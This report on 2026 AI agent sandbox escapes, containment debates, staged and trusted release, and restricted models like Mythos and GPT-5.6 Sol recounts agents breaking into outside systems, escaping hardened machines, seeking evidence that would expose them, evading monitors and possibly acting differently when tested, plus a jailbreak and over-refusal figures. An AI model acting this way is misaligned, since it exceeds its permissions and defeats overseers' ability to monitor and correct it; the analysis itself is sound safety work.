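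Anthropic's first known case involved an internal version of Mythos that gained unauthorised access. According to Booth, the company found out when the model emailed one of its researchers, who was eating lunch in a park. Anthropic disclosed the case in April. After the Hugging Face incident, it searched its own records and found three cases in which Claude had entered outside organisations' real systems during hacking tests. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that in mid-August Anthropic still held that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. About two weeks later it paused some of its own training, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

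During a test in July, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 entered a real website, where it read information and altered a database. 程, who reports this case, also names Google among the companies whose models caused safety incidents from the summer onwards. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took 19 unauthorised actions in the hacking exercise that AISI disclosed in August.

Ranking the companies by these numbers would be unwise, because a developer with few reported incidents may have contained its models well or may not have looked hard for failures. Booth also points out that the laws in California and New York require a report only when an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. No law obliged OpenAI to disclose even the Hugging Face break-in.

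### Careless engineering or models too capable to contain?

On one reading, these were ordinary security failures that competent engineers know how to prevent. O'Brien (2026), in *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?*, takes this view and blames flawed evaluations, not rogue models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, has audited security at technology companies and safety in systems such as nuclear plants. She told Booth that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure" and that OpenAI's had never been truly sealed, because it allowed a connection for downloading software. Nuclear plants, by contrast, often use an air gap, which leaves a system with no connection to outside networks.

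Much of the record supports her. The September escape began with a configuration error, and a similar mistake had put Anthropic's supposedly offline tests on the open internet. In July, OpenAI had not switched on the reasoning monitors it already used elsewhere. It calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also found that a model's tendency to attack the surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT.

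These calculations call for some caution. OpenAI improved its monitors knowing what had happened in the July incident, so that incident is an easy test for them. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that test AI safety, examined OpenAI's internal system and found several new weaknesses, one of which could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it uses, but the two groups had not verified the fixes. An earlier alert also might not have changed the outcome, since the staff who received one on 27 June let the test continue.

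The other reading is that models have become so capable that engineers can no longer keep up. An OpenAI employee told Booth that models had broken out of sandboxes before and that the company always tried to close the gaps, but "it's impossible to patch every single thing that a creative AI can do". In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra of METR, who spent six days at OpenAI reviewing the incident with two colleagues, calls it a "losing battle" to concentrate only on securing test environments. She says the agents will be much more capable in six months and, if they have the same motives, will look just as hard for the next gap.

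The best evidence for this view comes from OpenAI's own repairs. After July the company cut all but a few necessary connections between its training environment and the outside world, then had teams of agents attack what remained. The agents found flaws in almost all of the remaining connected services, each of which gave them a limited way to reach the internet. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that they also escaped from hardened virtual machines and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated from each other. Carelessness is a weak explanation for these failures, because OpenAI had spent weeks strengthening the environment and had a strong motive to get it right.

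The same exercise also gives some reason for hope, because OpenAI's agents found the flaws before a misbehaving model used them, and the company fixed them before training resumed. A developer can repeat such an attack whenever it has a stronger model to run it. It can also remove a connection, which protects against flaws in it that nobody has found yet. These remedies have limits, because a misbehaving model needs only one gap that the developer missed.

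Neither reading explains everything. Carelessness explains the individual incidents well, especially how long the July one lasted. But models have become so capable that a software sandbox with a few approved connections, which would have been enough a year or two earlier, no longer reliably contains the strongest ones. Physical separation still seems to work, as far as the public record shows, since no developer has reported a model crossing an air gap. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network also wants stronger containment, but told Booth that people should prepare for a world in which even the best practices are not good enough.

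Cotra also wants developers to train models that are not inclined to cheat. She compares the agents to students who steal an answer key and then hunt for the surveillance footage that might expose them. Her team's findings are somewhat uncertain because three people had to make sense of more than 70,000 messages and files in six days, and they relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the hack. They do not believe that agent deceived them, but they cannot confirm this.

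### Do newer models try less often?

Developers have begun to measure how often a model breaks the rules when given an opportunity. OpenAI built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted tempting targets in the surrounding systems. Without the public product's safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

Anthropic ran a comparable test in a sandbox it had deliberately weakened. Help Net Security reported the results in November 2026, in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, another recent model.

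The fall from 39% to 3.1% in less than six months suggests that a developer can substantially reduce a model's inclination to leave a sandbox, at least in situations like those in the test. This is evidence against the most pessimistic version of the second reading, which assumes that each new model will be as inclined to leave as the last.

The figures are weak evidence of how well a sandbox holds, because Anthropic left this one open on purpose. A model needed no special skill to get out, so a low score means only that it usually stayed inside. Mythos 5.2 could be better than Mythos 5 at breaking out of an intact sandbox and still score lower on this test. The 3.1% figure is also not an estimate of how often the model misbehaves in ordinary work, where such opportunities are probably rarer.

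The rate is also less reassuring for a developer that runs many agents. If each of 50 tasks offered a similar opportunity, and each carried the same independent risk, the chance of at least one violation would be:

1 − (1 − 0.031)<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.79

That is about 79%. The true risk could be higher or lower because real tasks are not independent. In July, for example, one agent's discovery quickly became available to many others.

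The score might also be low partly because Mythos 5.2 suspected it was being tested. It voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic rated the risk of dangerous high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low, but a developer that used the 3.1% to justify a weaker sandbox would be taking much the same risk that went badly for OpenAI in July.

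## How does graduated release work?

Graduated release depends on the developer still being able to observe how people use the model, change it, and withdraw it after giving a group of users access. All three become harder as more people get access, and the developer loses most of this control when it publishes the weights.

### What the developer keeps at each stage

| Stage | Can observe | Can change | Can withdraw |
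|---|---|---|---|
| **Internal deployment** | Everything the model does, if staff keep logs and read them | The model, its safeguards and its permissions | The whole model, without cutting off a customer |
| **Outside testers** | Tests on the developer's servers, and what testers report | The same, though a change may make earlier results out of date | The testers' access, but not what they have learned |
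| **Vetted partners** | Requests from known organisations, within the limits of their contracts | Safeguards and permitted uses, partner by partner | One partner's access, or everyone's |
| **General access through an interface** | Requests from a very large number of accounts, mostly by automated monitoring | Safeguards and usage limits, for all users at once | An account, an ability or the whole model, at a cost to customers who rely on it |
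| **Open weights** | Only what people publish or report | Only later versions | Nothing that people have already downloaded |

These powers do little good unless somebody uses them. Developers can observe a model best during internal deployment, yet people at OpenAI saw signs of trouble in May 2026 and didn't begin a full investigation until July.

General access comes in two forms, which *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) treats separately. With hosted access, people type requests into the developer's own website or app. With access through an application programming interface (API), outside programmers connect their own software to the model. The developer still receives every request, but may not know who is using the programmer's product. When OpenAI offered API access to its language model GPT-3 in 2020, it reviewed the applications people wanted to build. Shevlane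 reports that a chatbot limited to mathematics questions would probably have passed, but that OpenAI wanted to avoid open-ended chatbots.

A large number of users will find problems that a small group misses, and a developer can quickly withdraw a model it hosts. Meta withdrew the public demo of its language model Galactica within three days, after users pointed out risks such as disinformation.

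Once a developer has released a model's weights openly, its main remaining tool for controlling use is a licence, which is hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that people used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence explicitly prohibited.

A model does not have to pass through all five stages. Most developers of the strongest models stop at general access, and Anthropic stopped one stage earlier with Mythos Preview. A leak can also make a model skip stages. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on its own servers and planned to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them 12 days after the hosted release.

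### The gradient of release and structured access

Solaiman, who had earlier been lead author of OpenAI's report on the release of GPT-2, replaced the old choice between open and closed AI with a gradient of six levels, based on systems announced between 2018 and 2022. A system can be fully closed, in staged release, hosted, available through an API, downloadable or fully open. Downloadable systems come with their weights, and fully open ones also come with everything else, including the training data. Outsiders can audit and study more open systems more thoroughly, but developers have less control over the risks. More closed releases leave more power with a few rich companies.

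Staged release fits awkwardly on this gradient because it is a way of moving between levels of access, unlike the other entries, which are fixed levels. Solaiman treats gating, or choosing who gets in, as a further decision that a developer can combine with hosted, API or downloadable access. Gating a download is unreliable because researchers share files with colleagues, but it still makes the model harder to obtain.

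*Structured access* explains why an interface gives so much more control than a download. A model is both a tool and information that people can copy and inspect. A developer can share only part of the information, as a biologist might publish a paper without its methods, but will rarely find an amount that allows the good uses and prevents the bad ones. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft. Its researchers worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The file was useless without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online had the whole chatbot.

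An interface lets people use a model without having a copy of it, so the developer can set rules for particular purposes and change them later. For GPT-3, OpenAI allowed uses such as extracting keywords, banned spam, and judged sensitive uses such as social media posts case by case. Shevlane suggests that outside researchers could also study a model this way, by sending the developer a program that analyses the model's internal workings. The developer could run it and return the results.

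One objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in the companies that own the interfaces. Shevlane replies that publishing the weights lets everyone use a model without giving anyone a say in how others use it, and that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. This answer is good in principle, but developers still make most of these decisions themselves and have a commercial interest in the outcome.

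Other authors have proposed taking some decisions away from developers. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report that predates Shevlane's paper, recommends audits during a staged release and a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access. An auditor chosen by the developer might hesitate to publish unflattering results for fear of losing access. Özcan and colleagues, writing later, want openness to depend on demonstrated safety, and complain that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to open.

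Toh and Jain divide access into tiers for learning, exploration and frontier work. They rate each system on its capability, its autonomy, its field of use, and its purpose and safety record. The highest rating decides the tier, so a developer could not get a powerful agent into the open tier by calling it a teaching aid.

### What should move a model to the next stage?

The tests a developer needs to run on a model depend on who will get access next. Before staff get the model, the developer needs to know whether it might damage the company's own systems. Before the public gets it, the developer also needs to know how much it would help an unskilled person do serious harm. Toh and Jain would give the most weight to tests of dangerous abilities and treat the amount of computing used in training as only a rough guide.

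If those tests find a dangerous ability, the developer has to show that its safeguards work against people who try to get around them. For open weights, the safeguards must survive attempts to train them away, because a test of the original model is poor evidence about the altered copies people will make.

A safeguard can change after it passes a test. For *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) put 398 risky biology questions to four leading models in May and again on 2 July. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-5.5's fell from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20's fell from 80.2% to 68.0%. Only Claude Opus 4.8's rate stayed at about 95%. A developer that relies on a safeguard therefore has to keep testing it after release.

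Experience from the previous stage is more useful for predicting some dangers than others. If a model has behaved well with 50 partners, that is decent evidence about accidents, since the model will do similar work for the next 5,000 customers, but weak evidence about misuse, because the developer chose partners who seemed unlikely to misuse it.

The last consideration is whether defenders have had time to prepare. A model that finds software flaws is less dangerous after maintainers have fixed those flaws and users have installed the fixes, which can take much longer than finding the flaws. Solaiman notes that stages have no standard length, and that substantial research on a system's social effects usually takes weeks or months and sometimes years.

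Without a criterion of this kind, a stage only delays the release, because the developer will go ahead whatever it learns. A simple check is to ask what finding would have stopped the next step. A delay can still be worthwhile if defenders use it, but its length should then depend on how much work they have to do. The developer should write the criterion down before the stage begins, because by the end customers will be waiting and a competitor may have released something similar. The criterion should also specify which findings would return the model to the previous stage, which is possible as long as the developer hosts it.

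### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI made the first well-known attempt at staged release with GPT-2, a language model trained on 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced the model on 14 February and explained why the company was withholding the full version. OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate spam, phishing and abusive or faked social media posts. It released only a much smaller version and called the decision an experiment.

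The plan to release larger versions step by step came in May. There were eventually four sizes, measured in parameters, another word for weights. For the credibility scores, researchers at Cornell University surveyed people on how believable they found each model's text.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% | – |
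| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% | 6.91 |

In May, OpenAI listed what it had considered before releasing the next size of the model, including how easily people could use it to produce coherent text, how soon others would build and publish something similar, the demand for good uses, and any evidence of abuse. OpenAI gave no threshold for any of these. Meanwhile, it shared the larger versions with selected partners under legal agreements. In August, it said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could still change its plan for the full model.

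The partners found some reasons for concern. In an earlier Cornell study, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*, although a person had chosen the GPT-2 samples. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained versions of GPT-2 that produced propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

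Detection was also difficult. In November OpenAI reported that its detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, a rate the company considered too low for the detector to be used alone. A rough calculation shows why. If the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and one text in 100 came from GPT-2, then among 10,000 texts it would catch 95 of the 100 by GPT-2 and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 by people. About five out of six flags would be false.

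OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse. It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. The Cornell scores also made it more willing to release the full model, because readers found that version only slightly more believable than the one already public. Comparing each model only with the last one is risky on its own, because small differences can add up to a large one over many releases.

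Commentators disagreed about whether OpenAI should withhold the full GPT-2 model. In The Gradient, Hugh Zhang's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) argued that suppression makes sense for destructive technologies such as nuclear weapons, but that deceptive ones lose most of their power once everybody knows about them, as happened with Photoshop. Zhang also thought GPT-2 was too incoherent to be dangerous. In the story OpenAI used to showcase the model, a herd of unicorns had one horn in one sentence and four in the next. He could accept a short delay before release, but wanted OpenAI to commit to a date. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, in the same magazine, defended the company, arguing that fake media was easier to produce than ever and that people relied more than ever on social media for the truth.

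Others doubted that withholding the model achieved much. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) quotes Vanya Cohen, a recent master's graduate who had recreated an open version of GPT-2 by late August. Cohen argued that OpenAI's caution had slowed research on countermeasures more than replication, since such models were the best tools for detecting the text they generate. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought that staged release was not particularly useful for a model so easy to copy, but that it might set a helpful precedent.

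The case showed that a company could organise a staged release, find partners to study an unreleased model, and persuade others, including Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI, to do something similar. It is much less clear whether the stages protected anyone. The lack of known misuse might mean that the caution worked or that the model was too weak to interest criminals, and OpenAI could not easily tell which, because every stage was a download that it could not monitor. By November, other developers had released larger language models, and OpenAI acknowledged that it was completing the plan partly to provide a "test case".

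OpenAI also could not have taken back any of the four versions of GPT-2, so Shevlane classes the release as selective disclosure rather than structured access. Shevlane also calls model size a very imprecise control, because the smaller versions were worse at everything, including harmless work. We can therefore learn little from this case about the hosted releases of 2026, in which a developer can monitor users and reverse the release.

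### How trusted access works

Toh and Jain describe a form of trusted access for more capable systems in which users register, prove their identity and accept a usage policy, and the developer records what they do. The developer also needs to know what applicants want to use the model for, which it can compare with their job and employer. It then gives the account extra permissions, so that the model answers requests it would refuse from an unverified user. These permissions work best when they are narrow, because a virologist who has passed a check, for example, has no obvious need for a model that writes exploits.

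Purpose is much harder to check than identity. A passport and a university post establish who someone is, but not what they intend now or will intend in a year. Marshall and colleagues list this difficulty among the main obstacles to trusted access in biology, along with impostors, shared credentials, and differences in how well institutions supervise their staff.

A verified user may also lend or sell their login, and the developer has no direct way of knowing that somebody else is using it. Monitoring may catch a buyer who sends far more requests than the owner did or asks about unrelated subjects, but a buyer who needs only a few answers in the owner's own field will be much harder to notice.

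A compromised partner is more serious because it doesn't require anyone there to be dishonest. An intruder who breaks into a vetted company's network can send requests in that company's name and receive the less restricted answers. Each new partner gives intruders another network to attack, and the developer does not control that network's security. The developer can limit the damage by giving partners only the abilities they need and by cutting off access quickly, which is another reason to keep the model on its own servers.

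Tighter checks exclude more people who ought to have access. Developers tend to rely on an applicant's institution because an employer's name is quick to verify. This works badly for an independent security researcher, a two-person start-up or a biologist at a university the developer has never heard of. Solaiman observes that the big AI companies are concentrated in Western countries while people use their systems worldwide, so unfamiliar applicants will often be foreign. A neutral board like the one proposed in the Stanford report could vouch for some of them, though it would need staff who can judge applicants from many fields and countries.

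### Matching users to content: the BioTIER proposal

BioTIER shows how a developer could decide which users get which answers. Marshall and colleagues, most of them at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, sorted biology into three sets. Fifteen specialists with doctorates then wrote 542 test questions.

| Content | Questions | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Related Biology:** harmless biology, and general or widely known facts about risky topics | 144 | Everyone |
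| **Biomedical DURC (dual-use research of concern):** detailed methods with scientific uses and a notable potential for misuse | 149 | Verified scientists whose institutions oversee their work |
| **Catastrophe Avoidance:** the small body of knowledge most useful for causing a catastrophe | 249 | Nobody, except specially vetted people who test the safeguards |

Under this scheme, a student who asks how a vaccine works gets an answer without a check. A virologist who wants a detailed laboratory method for altering a virus must be verified first, and a developer could still refuse if the question concerned one of the especially dangerous organisms that the US government regulates as "select agents". Even a verified virologist would not get an answer about evading the checks that companies make before they synthesise DNA, because that information belongs to the most dangerous set. Marshall and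 colleagues want developers to remove such material from the training data as well, so that a user who gets past the safeguards finds little to extract.

Sorting by content has the advantage that few people need checking, because most biologists' questions are in the open set. A researcher without an institution would lose access only to the middle set.

Current models distinguish poorly between these categories. When Marshall and colleagues put the questions to 52 models as an ordinary user would, refusal rates for the two restricted sets ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The most cautious models also refused too many of the questions that everybody should be able to ask. Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% of these, although its mistakes were mostly on topics close to the boundary, while most of the 52 models answered more than 98%.

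These results measure how models respond to unverified users and don't cover the verified tier. They also record only whether a model gave a substantive answer, which might have been wrong or of little practical use. But they show how much the effectiveness of one company's restrictions depends on those of other companies. DeepSeek-V3.1, whose weights anyone can download, answered 379 of the 398 restricted questions, so someone turned away by one developer can often put the same question to another model without being checked.

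## What did the restricted releases of 2026 achieve?

Several times in 2026, AI companies gave a powerful model to selected users first, sometimes by choice and sometimes because the US government insisted. The clearest result is that early users found security flaws in software much faster than the people responsible for it could fix them. It is harder to tell whether the restrictions protected anyone.

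### Three restricted models in April

Anthropic made the year's first restricted release, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company shared the model with eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and with over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It expected other developers to have similar models soon, and wanted the organisations behind widely used software to fix its flaws first. It also needed time to develop stronger safeguards, which it planned to test on a less dangerous model.

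In the published examples, Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code in video software that automated tools had tested five million times. The maintainers had already patched both. The software developer Simon Willison, who had no part in the programme, thought the restriction was justified (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*).

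A week later, OpenAI took a broader approach. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced GPT‑5.4‑Cyber, a version of GPT‑5.4 trained to refuse fewer security tasks. It can, for example, help an analyst look for flaws in a program without its source code. At first, only vetted security companies, organisations and researchers could use it, but OpenAI was also opening its trusted access programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. The company did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". A successor followed on 7 May, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

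Anthropic held back a new model that was much better at hacking than its previous one, whereas OpenAI had already released GPT‑5.4 and restricted only a more permissive version of it.

OpenAI's other restricted model that month, GPT‑Rosalind, was for biology. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) reports that on one task, predicting what unpublished RNA sequences do, the best of the model's ten attempts ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts. From 16 April OpenAI offered the model to qualified businesses in the United States, which had to show that they did legitimate research, had controls against misuse and limited access to approved staff. On 11 September it opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide. OpenAI tied this change to the end of the research preview, not to any finding about misuse, and kept the checks on who could apply.

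### The executive order and the ban

On 2 June President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for models with strong hacking abilities. Under this framework, developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the government would help to choose. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing.

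Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used a compulsory power anyway. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to Glasswing partners. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that the programme had by then grown to about 200 firms. The Commerce Department issued an export control directive that barred foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

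*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this directive an escalation in the use of export controls. Export controls are poorly suited to the danger. The directive sorted users by nationality, which is weak evidence of what they intend to do with a model, whereas trusted access tries to sort them by identity and purpose.

The models came back in two steps. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". These were over 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. 9to5Mac reports that, in exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, report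 malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future releases.

Many Glasswing partners, including all the foreign ones, had to wait longer for Mythos 5. Anthropic was still negotiating their access when the controls ended. They could presumably keep using Mythos Preview, since the directive did not cover it. But the delay conflicted with the programme's purpose, because people all over the world use and maintain the software that Glasswing was meant to secure.

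### The dispute over the ban

The administration feared that hostile actors could jailbreak the models, that is, get around their safeguards with carefully worded requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

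Some of the president's allies thought Anthropic had brought the scrutiny on itself. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) quotes David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers. Sacks complained that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon", though he conceded that there was some truth in the warning. Sacks has a point about the politics, because a company that calls one model too dangerous to release should expect officials to worry about the next.

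Anthropic replied on the day of the ban in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It complained that the government's letter gave no details of the concern, and argued that the same standard would halt all new releases by every leading developer. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Its later tests showed that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT‑5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration.

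Many security specialists agreed with Anthropic. Alex Stamos of Stanford University, formerly chief security officer at Facebook, told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the action had any factual basis. Stamos had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found only risks that other public models, including models made in China, also posed.

The critics have the better evidence on the narrow question of what the Amazon report showed. Most of it comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the answer, but Stamos reached the same conclusion. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own experts apparently thought well of safeguards that it had considered inadequate.

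The government's broader worry is more reasonable. A way around the safeguards came to light within three days of the launch, and Anthropic thinks someone will probably find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. But the remedy did little to address this worry. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report over 99% of the time, which is poor evidence of how well it blocks techniques that nobody has reported. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding, and Cybersecurity Dive points out that this could hinder researchers doing defensive work.

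Wingrove and Metz found it unclear what Anthropic had to do to satisfy the government, so other developers could learn little from the case about what would get a model banned or cleared. Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. One criterion is how much more a jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools do, and the Amazon technique would presumably score low on it.

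### OpenAI's approved customers

OpenAI announced its own restricted release on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. The administration had approved the partners, who numbered about 20. OpenAI complied but objected to making this standard, arguing that it keeps the best tools from defenders as well as from everyone else. In April the company had opposed central decisions about who may defend themselves, but the government was now making such a decision under a voluntary framework it had not finished designing.

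OpenAI released GPT‑5.6 Sol to the public 13 days later, on 9 July, after the administration approved a broad release. According to Quartz (2026), CAISI evaluated the model and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. Sam Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" in which officials raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them. That is a sensible way to review a model, but this account does not show how much safer the model became.

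The review also dealt with only one of the dangers. The break-in at Hugging Face began two days after the public launch, and GPT‑5.6 Sol's small role in it took place inside OpenAI, where limiting the number of customers could not have made a difference.

| Model | First release in 2026 | First users | Wider access | Ground for widening it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Mythos Preview** | 7 April | About 50 organisations | About 200 firms by early June; never public | Anthropic wanted to secure more critical software |
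| **GPT‑5.4‑Cyber** | 14 April | Vetted security specialists | Successor for vetted users from 7 May | OpenAI had a newer model |
| **GPT‑Rosalind** | 16 April | Qualified US businesses | Eligible organisations worldwide, 11 September | The research preview ended |
| **Claude Fable 5** | 9 June; offline from 12 June | The public | The public again, 1 July | The government lifted its controls after Anthropic added a classifier and made commitments |
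| **Claude Mythos 5** | 9 June; offline from 12 June | Glasswing partners | Over 100 US organisations, 26 June | The government cleared them as trusted partners |
| **GPT‑5.6 Sol** | 26 June | About 20 approved customers | The public, 9 July | The government approved the release after an evaluation |

Hardly any of these steps depended on the model passing a published test. The closest thing to such a test was Anthropic's condition that it develop much stronger safeguards before releasing a Mythos-class model to the public. Anthropic itself judged when it had met this condition.

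### What Glasswing found

Project Glasswing had the clearest purpose of these releases, so its results are the best evidence of whether defenders used their head start. Its partners had two to three months before the public could use a model of similar skill, depending on which release is counted. Fable 5 reached the public 63 days after the programme began. GPT‑5.6 Sol, which OpenAI considers competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of writing exploits, was released 93 days after the programme began. Both models had safeguards against hacking. Some partners had a longer head start, because they had already had access to Mythos Preview for several weeks when Anthropic announced it.

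The restricted releases helped find many serious software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an initial update of 22 May with the same main title as the launch page, reports that Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. The latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual.

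These companies had staff to repair their own software, but volunteers maintain much open-source software, and a stranger's report adds to their unpaid work. Anthropic itself used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The scans produced 23,019 possible flaws, of which the model rated 6,202 high or critical. By 22 May, reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 1,587, or 90.6%, were real flaws and that 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated.

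Anthropic had reported far fewer of these flaws to maintainers. It had reported 530 of high or critical severity, and maintainers had patched 75 of those, or about 14%. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

Anthropic gave three explanations: most maintainers were still early in the 90 days that the industry normally allows before the finder of a flaw makes it public, some had probably patched flaws without announcing it, and, it acknowledged, the model was adding to the load on an overburdened system. It put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but this average can include only flaws that maintainers have already patched.

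In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project a "fantastic PR move", denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures whose details it would not release. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold some details, since describing an unpatched flaw helps attackers, but this meant that outsiders could not check the most impressive figure, the 10,000.

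The update also contains some evidence that much of this work does not require a restricted model. Anthropic had recently begun selling a tool that lets companies scan and repair their own code with Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could use. In three weeks, customers used it to patch over 2,100 flaws. OpenAI had reported in April that its similar tool had helped repair over 3,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mythos Preview may have found subtler flaws than these tools could, but repairs went fastest where the people who received the findings owned the code and had the staff to change it.

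### How many flaws did maintainers fix?

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws it has found in open-source software, and VulnCheck, a security company, has repeatedly checked it. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that only 202 flaws were marked as fixed. When VulnCheck repeated the count in November, the ledger had 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

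| Anthropic's open-source findings | Early September | Early November |
|---|---|---|
| **All findings, most of them unchecked** | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| **Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed** | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| **Marked fixed** | 202 | 217 |
| **Withdrawn** | 245 | 419 |
| **Duplicates of known flaws** | 2 | 1,654 |

In about two months, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and marked only 15 more as fixed. Of the 5,083 flaws it had either reported or marked fixed by November, about 4% were marked fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) concludes from this that the programme is overloading the people it was supposed to help.

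The true number of repairs is probably higher than the ledger shows. Garrity noticed that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws in September, twice the ledger's count, and could not reconcile the two. Garrity took this as a sign of careless record-keeping, which seems likely, but the ledger's count may well be the wrong one. Even 421 would have been less than a fifth of the flaws Anthropic had reported by then.

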